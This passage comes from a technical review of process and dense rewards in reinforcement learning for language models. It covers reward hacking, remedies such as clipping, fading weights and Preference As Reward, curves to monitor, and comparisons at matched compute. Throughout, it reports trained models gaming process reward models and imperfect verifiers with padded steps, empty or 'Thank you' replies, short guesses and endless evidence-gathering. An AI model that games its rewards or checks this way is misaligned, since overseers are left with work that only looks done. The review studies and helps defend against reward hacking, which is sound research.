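| Correct, one extra sentence | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Wrong, ten extra sentences | 7.9 | −1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

All three remedies rank the correct solutions first again, and none rewards the extra sentence. Differencing still leaves a smaller incentive to add steps. With $\lambda=1$, PPO credits the last step with the outcome alone but every earlier step with the outcome plus its own score, so writing one more step gets more credit than finishing. Clipping the scores before differencing removes this incentive because no step's score can then be above zero.

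In Gao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correctness alone gave 30.6% accuracy, compared with 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differencing and 31.4% with both. The remedies prevented the damage but raised accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Standardising the process scores only delayed the decline, with accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five. A fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length could both still favour the padding in artificially padded solutions.

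PURE gained more. When Cheng and colleagues summed the process scores, training collapsed by step 25. When they used the minimum score instead, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on process rewards alone averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on correctness alone. It matched the accuracy of correctness-only training in about 30% as many steps. Supplying the correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but almost all of this gain came from one small competition test. Without that test, the three averages lie between 45.3% and 46.0%.

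The minimum also delayed hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used process rewards alone, the process reward eventually rose while correctness fell, in one case at step 270. The model learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM that processes text from left to right does not penalise such a reply, because the reply contains no error and the PRM cannot detect that no solution will follow. The minimum may encourage these replies, since each additional step is another chance to lower the score.

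Newer PRMs have the same weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems using PRM scores alone. Its rewards rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style. With one PRM, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the other, whose scores they combined by taking the minimum, it avoided errors by writing very little of substance. In a separate test, they searched for meaningless tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A hundred such tokens raised the most vulnerable PRM's score from 0.24 to 0.95. The PRM that used the minimum resisted this attack, with its score falling from 0.66 to 0.44, but the model still hacked it during training.

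Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM without correctness labels and compared it with a supervised PRM trained on labelled solutions. A model trained against the supervised PRM quickly exploited it. Hacking still occurred with the unsupervised PRM, but it was less frequent and less severe. A good benchmark score also gives little protection against hacking. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks test whether a PRM can locate errors and rank solutions, not how it behaves when a model optimises text against its scores.

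### Fading out the process reward

Keeping an outcome reward throughout training does not rule out hacking. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model had to choose, order and trim shots, and add sound and transitions, which the study calls the Fine Cut. They trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks, then tested each model four times on 81 tasks from films not used in training. Automatic checks and a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge scored the finished edits.

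Two of the runs added a process reward to GRPO. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn −1, 0 or +1, and the team averaged three judgements. They compared each turn's score with those at the same position in the other attempts, standardised the difference, and added it to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. One run kept this weight throughout. The other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, using this weight at update $u$:

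$$w_u=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

The weight falls quickly at first, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
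| Process reward, fading weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |
| Teacher with reference answers | 0.277 | 0.162 | 41.1 | 1.5% |
| Teacher with suggestions for each turn | 0.044 | 0.000 | 11.8 | 0.0% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model made 166 tool calls per attempt, three times as many as with the outcome reward alone, and often gathered evidence until it ran out of turns without submitting an edit.

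The judge's scoring rules may explain the problem. A turn that found relevant new information earned +1, while routine file operations earned 0, so a turn spent saving the result could score lower than another inspection at the same position. The model was not simply adding up rewards from extra turns, because each turn received only its own process score. If the scoring rules were the cause, limiting the total process reward would not have solved the problem.

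Fading the process reward's weight kept much of the early benefit. The model still looked at more frames than the outcome-only model (130 per attempt versus 84), but it usually finished. Nearly 90% of its overall gain over outcome-only training came from the Fine Cut, which took the outcome-only model 65 turns on average. On the three shorter kinds of task, the average was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 without any process reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix more good and bad turns, which a single advantage cannot separate. Their analysis is not independent support for this explanation, because the judge that rated the turns also supplied the process reward.

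Each result comes from one training run. The fading run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, and the team chose when to fade after seeing the fixed-weight run's curves. A practitioner could do the same by saving checkpoints, waiting for the process and outcome curves to diverge, and restarting from a checkpoint before that point with a weight that decreases during training. A simpler alternative is to use a lower fixed weight. Singh and colleagues found that a high one can reduce accuracy even in short mathematics runs.

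The last two rows of the table show that a signal on every token may not help. In these runs, the model (the student) learned to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself (the teacher) that was given extra information. Reference answers barely changed the teacher's predictions, and the student barely changed either. Suggestions from Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the teacher's predictions about fifteen times as much, and the student's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. These failures were not reward hacking, since the runs used no reward. The comparison with the other runs is uneven, because the teacher runs sampled one attempt per task instead of eight.

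### When an easier reward takes over

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that two reasonable rewards can produce a bad result together. They used GRPO to train models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for a response under 200 tokens. The two aims are compatible, since short correct solutions exist, but the models stopped reasoning and guessed in about nine tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

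| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% |

The model learned to give short answers because brevity was easier to achieve than correctness. Almost any guess is short, while even a careful attempt at a hard problem often fails, so short guesses earned a higher average reward early in training. The more often the model guessed, the fewer correct solutions it had to learn from.

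Giving the easier reward a smaller weight did not reliably prevent reward hacking. In another experiment, any negative answer earned the second reward, to imitate a faulty checker. Giving this reward 10% of the total weight was harmless for the larger model, but the smaller one ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as it does with process scores. Standardising each reward separately, or leaving out the division, also failed when the two rewards had equal weights. Li and colleagues did not report combining either change with a small weight, which would be a fairer test of the methods for process rewards.

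Their own remedy makes the second reward conditional on the first. With $R$ for correctness and $B$ for brevity, both either 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$\frac{R\,(1+B)}{2}$$

The reward was 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. Responses became 33% to 44% shorter than when only correctness was rewarded, but accuracy fell by three to five percentage points. Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short did not work, because a long correct solution then earned no more than a guess.

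The same condition can protect a process reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a programming method that makes the process reward depend on whether the code runs successfully. However, if every response in a group fails, their rewards stay tied. With preference scores, a practitioner would also have to choose a threshold for success, such as scoring higher than a reference response.

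### Bounding a preference score

Preference As Reward (PAR), from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, was designed for learned preference rewards. It compares the response's score with that of a reference response $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, written by the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

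Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the new response. PAR shapes the reward without making it denser, because it still gives a single reward at the last token and does not identify which tokens contributed to it.

The sigmoid reduces the reward for raising a score that is already high. Raising a response from 0 to 2 points above the reference increases its reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but going from 4 to 6 points adds less than 0.02. The sigmoid never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, but it can change which policy is best. A policy that always scores 2 points above the reference averages 0.88 under PAR, while one that scores 0 half the time and 6 the other half averages 0.75, even though its average raw score is higher (3 points rather than 2).

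Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared it with the starting model, using a length-controlled win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running average | 0.03% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The run with the original score is a weak baseline because it used a very small KL coefficient, 0.005, and the team found that either a larger coefficient or a simple cap on the reward greatly reduced the hacking. PAR also shrinks the reward, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. But standardising the reward also controls its scale, and that run still collapsed, so the change in scale cannot fully explain PAR's result.

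On a second dataset, PPO with the original score eventually collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, both versions improved gradually. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was that training kept producing good checkpoints for longer, which makes it easier to stop before performance collapses.

The effect was smaller under GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original score and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the original score did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no critic, since a critic has trouble learning from very large rewards. GRPO's normalisation offers another reason, because when all the responses in a group score far above the reference, the sigmoid squeezes their rewards together,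 but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again.

### What to monitor

The most useful safeguard is a measure of quality that never enters the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, computes such a score throughout training and gives it zero weight in the update. For preference training, a judge model from a different family can score responses to a fixed set of prompts, and people can check a sample of its verdicts. An automatic check is not always enough, because a model can exploit the checker. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of responses that an imperfect verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

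Every reward needs its own curve, since a combined total can rise while the most important part falls.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Process reward rises, outcome reward falls | The model is exploiting the process reward. Go back to an earlier checkpoint and fade the weight, or make the process reward conditional on the outcome. |
| All rewards rise, held-out judge's score falls | The outcome or preference reward is also open to exploitation. Stop, and repair or bound it. |
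| Length or number of steps rises, held-out score does not | Extra steps earn too much. Clip the scores or limit their total. |
| Responses become very short or have only one step | The model is guessing, or avoiding errors by writing little. Check any brevity reward, minimum-based score or baseline for each step. |
| Repetition or cut-off text appears in responses marked correct | The checker is accepting bad responses, and collapse may be close. |
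| Entropy drops suddenly as one reward jumps | The model has probably settled on a template. Read the responses. |
| KL divergence rises quickly, held-out score stays flat | The model is moving into text that the reward model may not score reliably. |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It can also fall in healthy training as the model becomes more certain, so a drop is weak evidence of reward hacking unless another curve looks wrong. KL divergence is worth logging even when training has no KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the penalty. KL divergence should be measured per token, since a nine-token guess can have a small total simply because it is short. When Li and colleagues trained on each reward alone, the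 easily exploited rewards produced 2.8 to 23 times as much divergence per token as the correctness reward did.

Reward hacking that is obvious to a reader may not show up in metrics. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists repetition, steps that are too short, and correct answers reached through wrong reasoning among the common signs of hacking. Fu and colleagues found responses full of impressive but meaningless phrases. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, one of their models praised the beaches at length and gave no prices.

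For preference rewards, the average predicted preference over the reference is also worth plotting. Fu and colleagues found that it tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, or a score gap of 1.4, and became unreliable above that. They recommend stopping when the PAR reward levels off, but in one GRPO run the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, so the final decision to stop should be based on the held-out judge's win rate.

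These checks have to run often. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, repetitive responses that the verifier marked correct first appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. They saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps. They then tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure did not detect, which shows that a measure can stop working as a warning sign once it is part of the reward.

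## Testing whether a dense reward repays its compute

A dense reward that the model cannot exploit may still be a poor use of compute. Researchers often compare methods after the same number of updates, but an update with a dense reward can take many times as much compute as one without. Singh and colleagues compared methods given equal compute, in 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All their tasks were mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned preference rewards.

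### Two budgets

The first budget is a fixed number of generated tokens, including those in the continuations sampled for the Monte-Carlo reward and in the groups that dynamic sampling discards. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model studied most, the budget was 12.25 million tokens, enough for about 50 updates with four continuations at each of five cuts.

The second budget is training time on one type of GPU. The result can differ under this budget because some tokens take longer than others. The software generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them, whereas ordinary responses also go through the slower update step.

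Runs with the same random seed used the same prompts and evaluation samples, so the team could compare methods seed by seed and remove much of the noise. Accuracy was the share of correct solutions among eight sampled for each of 200 test problems. Differences below are in percentage points.

A small study can miss a difference because its results are noisy. The team therefore also used equivalence tests, which count two methods as equal only if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within a set margin, usually two points either way. They wrote down the hypotheses, main comparisons and margins before each study, but in internal files rather than a public registry.

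One of the controls for side effects was a stricter answer checker. The usual checker accepted the last number in a response if the model had not put its answer in a box, and some models gradually stopped using boxes. The stricter checker ended this drift without lowering accuracy.

### More updates beat better ones

After 50 updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with the Monte-Carlo reward and four continuations scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO. Plain GRPO could make 584 updates with the same number of tokens, and it then scored 14.3 points higher than the Monte-Carlo run. At equal training time, plain GRPO led by 7.8 points.

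The table shows a repetition on twelve new seeds, which also tried fewer continuations. Each figure is the Monte-Carlo reward's accuracy minus plain GRPO's.

| Continuations per cut | Updates within the token budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Using one continuation instead of four lost little precision, because the randomness of the continuations contributed only 4% of the mean squared size of the four-continuation update. But even with one continuation per cut, continuations made up 70% of all generated tokens.

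The size of the deficit depends on the set-up. With four continuations, it was 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and 9.8 on school arithmetic. The main experiment limited responses to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the starting model's attempts. Part of the training therefore taught the model to finish in time, which probably favoured the method with more updates. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

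A learned critic requires no continuations. The team used a simple regression to predict the value of each partial response from the model's internal state. At equal tokens, accuracy was 0.4 points lower than with plain GRPO when they rewarded changes in the prediction, and 0.7 points higher when they subtracted the prediction as a baseline. Both results were equivalent to plain GRPO within a two-point margin. Fitting the critic increased training time by nearly a quarter, and at equal time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below plain GRPO, respectively.

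A small pilot used a frozen 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Training on its step scores with *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO reduced accuracy to 4%, compared with 41% for plain GRPO, and adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. When the reward model served only as a baseline, accuracy matched plain GRPO's.

### Longer runs and a heavier weight

The comparisons at equal time stopped when the faster method had used up its token budget, so the runs with Monte-Carlo rewards had little time to catch up. In a further study, Singh and colleagues trained four variants for longer, with the 768-token limit and eight seeds. They compared each variant with plain GRPO at about 1.3 GPU-hours, when plain GRPO had used up its token budget.

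| Variant | Difference from plain GRPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| Value differences, four optimiser steps per batch | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

No variant showed a gain, although the interval for the variant with one continuation includes a small gain. That variant took about 25% longer than plain GRPO to reach the same accuracy. Training on the continuations uses tokens that would otherwise be discarded, but each update then took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for plain GRPO.

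The 12.4-point loss from a heavily weighted step reward, mentioned earlier, came from a separate study that compared methods after 32 updates, regardless of compute. The run with the largest weight, 5, also normalised the reward differently, so its loss does not measure the effect of weight alone. A weight of 4 with the ordinary normalisation still lost 10.5 points, though the evidence for that loss was weaker.

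### What a gradient test can predict

A gradient test takes much less compute than a training run. It uses a fixed batch of responses to check whether the dense reward's update points in a reference direction that should raise accuracy. The Monte-Carlo reward's cosine similarity of 0.84, reported earlier, came from this kind of test. But a reward can pass the test and still lower accuracy during training. In one run that weighted the dense reward heavily, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or higher while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The reference direction also comes from sampled continuations, so a high similarity partly shows that two estimates of the same quantity agree.

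A second test takes noise into account. Let $u$ be the update and $h$ a separate estimate of the gradient of accuracy. If $L$ measures how quickly that gradient can change, a step of size $\eta$ improves accuracy by at least about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\langle u,h\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$$

Choosing the best $\eta$ gives

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u,h\rangle\big)^2}{2L\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}$$

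The factor $2L$ is the same for every method, so the rest of the expression can measure efficiency. With four continuations, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update but 0.145 times as efficient per token.

The team used per-token efficiency to forecast accuracy. They assumed that training on the whole budget with a reward whose efficiency is 0.45 would reach the same accuracy as plain GRPO with 45% of the budget. Plain GRPO's final accuracy was 41.2%.

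| Continuations per cut | Efficiency per token | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 27.5% | 26.3% |

The test ranked the three rewards correctly, but they were almost equally efficient per update, so token counts alone would have given the same order. It ranked the two learned critics in the wrong order. The version that rewards changes in value scored higher, at 1.36 against 1.15, but the baseline version finished 1.1 points ahead.

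Averaged over training, the forecasts for all five rewards were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high. The test describes one step from the starting model, with the ideal step size for each reward. Real training takes many steps at a fixed learning rate, and the optimiser, Adam, rescales them while the model changes. The error matters little when a method loses by 15 points, but it is as large as the gains practitioners usually hope to detect.

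### What the same compute bought elsewhere

The tokens spent on continuations could instead go to more updates on better-chosen prompts. For each update, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts and used the model's internal state to predict its success on each. They trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two random ones. Selecting prompts this way generates no extra tokens.

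With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points over 54 seeds, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8 over 60 seeds. With the same training time, they gained 1.0 and 0.5. Both models also gained on 1,543 test problems that no earlier study had used. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates did not reproduce the gains, so they came from the method's choice of prompts. The other four models showed no significant gain with the same range of problem difficulty.

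At the usual learning rate, prompt selection increased the share of groups with both right and wrong answers by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. A higher share of these mixed groups therefore doesn't prove that training has improved. The average predicted success rate of the candidate prompts was a better guide to whether selection would help. Selection tended to help when this average was below 50%, because it then moved training towards easier prompts. When selection targeted prompts with a 25% chance of success, the gain disappeared on both models.

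Dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points on the two smaller Qwen3 models when token budgets were equal, because the groups it discarded counted towards the budget. However, *DAPO* argues for dynamic sampling on the basis of training time, and the equal-time comparisons do not include this method.

Tuning the learning rate improved plain GRPO nearly as much as prompt selection did. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised plain GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points, matching prompt selection at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a doubled constant rate lowered accuracy by about three points, but starting at double the rate and reducing it steadily to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of prompt selection. Much of the gain came from faster early progress. On Qwen3-0.6B, with the strict checker, the gain shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training lasted twice as long.

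### Why VinePPO found a gain

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence for Monte-Carlo credit. The method keeps PPO but replaces the critic with nine continuations sampled from every reasoning step. It beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of mathematics problems when every method trained on the same number of responses, not counting the continuations.

The paper also compares the method's training time, but only with PPO's. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.51 times less time. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the reported figures are 9 times fewer steps and 3.0 times less time. The 3.0 figure looks too high, because an average step took 380 seconds with the method and 80 with PPO, which would make the method only about 1.9 times faster.

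Those results are consistent with the matched-compute study because PPO is a slower baseline than GRPO. PPO has to train a critic, and in these experiments the critic was poor at the task that mattered, comparing possible next steps. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Its explained variance was still between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can probably score that well by telling easy problems from hard ones, so high explained variance does not show that it can compare steps within a response.

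The recipes differ in other ways too:

| | VinePPO | Value-difference variant in the matched-compute study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-tuned model |
| Where continuations start | Every reasoning step | Five fixed token positions |
| Continuations per point | 9 | 4 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 64 |
| KL penalty | Small | None |

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that increasing the number of continuations from one to three to nine raised accuracy and made training faster overall, whereas fewer continuations did better in the matched-compute study. No experiment isolates the cause of this difference. One possibility is that sampled values were VinePPO's only source of credit, so their noise mattered more than when GRPO's group comparison supplied most of the signal.

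VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at any given training accuracy. If good training problems are harder to obtain than GPU time, spending more compute on each one may therefore be sensible, even when doing so gives worse results at equal compute.

### Sampling continuations only where they matter

A more recent method for agents avoids most of the sampling. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to groups in which some but fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A judge model compares the successes with the failures and picks one short segment of a successful attempt that may have made the difference. The software then samples eight continuations from just before the segment and eight from just after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the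 software adds the increase to the advantage of the segment's tokens.

This takes 16 continuations for an eligible group of eight attempts. The Monte-Carlo reward, with five cuts per attempt and four continuations per cut, takes 160 for a group of the same size.

| Average success over three agent tasks | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
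| GRPO with the same number of extra attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Credit for selected segments | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The control in the second row shows that sampling more attempts did not by itself produce the gain. The choice of segment also mattered. With randomly chosen segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO.

The evidence is still weaker than it looks. The reported spread comes from evaluating each trained model three times, so it does not measure variation between training runs. On the larger model, the method generated only 2% to 17% more tokens per update than GRPO, but on the search task each update took 62% longer, and GRPO did not get the extra time in the comparison. The judge also cost 4 to 11 cents per update. Finally, the method keeps only positive estimates, so some of the extra credit is noise. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a segment,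 estimates from eight continuations at each point will still show an increase 40% of the time.

### How far the results carry over

In the matched-compute study, one kind of dense reward, which needs many continuations, was a poor use of compute for small models on mathematics. Four of the six models belong to the Qwen family, and the team tested the other two only with prompt selection. The result could differ with larger models, longer responses or much larger budgets, especially once plain GRPO stops improving.

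The study did not test methods that split a preference score among tokens, such as Attention Based Credit and RED. These methods generate no continuations, so comparing them at equal tokens is almost the same as comparing them at equal updates. They avoid the extra token generation that outweighed the Monte-Carlo reward's benefit. It remains unclear whether they still speed up learning in PPO when the baseline and critic are well tuned.

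Preference rewards may also make extra updates less valuable. A sound checker for mathematics problems keeps rewarding correct answers however long training lasts, but a reward model learned from preferences becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text used to train the reward model. Training without a dense reward may therefore have to stop long before it uses a large compute budget. A dense reward that reached the same quality with less drift could then be worth some extra compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO achieved higher accuracy than PPO at the same KL divergence, but nobody has shown a similar advantage at matched compute with preference rewards.

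### A procedure for a fair test

1. **Tune the plain algorithm first.** Try several learning rates and at least one decaying schedule. Give the dense version the same number of trials, including those for its weight.
2. **Fix the final measure.** For preference training, choose one that never enters the reward. For checkable tasks, use a strict checker.
3. **Write down the budget, the main comparison and the smallest gain worth having** before starting the main runs.
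4. **Log every cost by stage.** Count continuations, discarded groups, judge calls and reward-model passes, and measure the time that each takes.
5. **Add a control that spends the same compute differently.** Extra ordinary responses are the obvious choice. For token rewards, also try shuffling them within each response, which keeps their total but removes the information about where credit belongs.
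6. **Use paired seeds.** In two of the prompt-selection studies, the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 and 1.6 points. Detecting a one-point gain with 80% probability would take about 13 pairs at the first value and 22 at the second.
7. **Compare at equal tokens and at equal time,** and give the result at equal updates beside them. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the test has not settled the question.
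8. **Repeat any gain** on new seeds and new prompts, and preferably on a second model.

### Working out the token budget

A short calculation can rule out many candidates before any of this. Let $B$ be the token budget, $c$ the tokens generated for one plain update, and $m$ the extra tokens that the dense reward needs for each ordinary one. The number of updates is

$$N=\frac{B}{c\,(1+m)}$$

Suppose the budget is 100 million tokens and each update uses 64 prompts with eight 1,000-token responses per prompt, so $c$ is 512,000. With evenly spaced cuts, each continuation again averages half a response.

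| Method | Extra tokens $m$ | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| No dense reward, or splitting an existing score | 0 | 195 |
| One segment in a third of the groups, 16 continuations each | 0.33 | 146 |
| Two cuts in every response, four continuations each | 4 | 39 |
| Five cuts in every response, four continuations each | 10 | 18 |

The plain run's learning curve shows how large a lead the dense reward needs. If plain training scores 60% after 39 updates and 66% after 195, the method with two cuts must lead by more than six points at its 39th update to beat plain training at equal tokens. In the main experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain GRPO gained 15.8 points between its 50th and 584th updates, so the Monte-Carlo reward's 1.5-point lead was far too small.

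The same calculation works for time, with seconds in place of tokens. In the twelve-seed repetition, an update with four continuations per cut used 12 times as many tokens as a plain one but took only 3.8 times as long. About twenty timed updates of each method are enough to estimate both ratios. The plain run has to come first because its curve determines the lead that every candidate must exceed.
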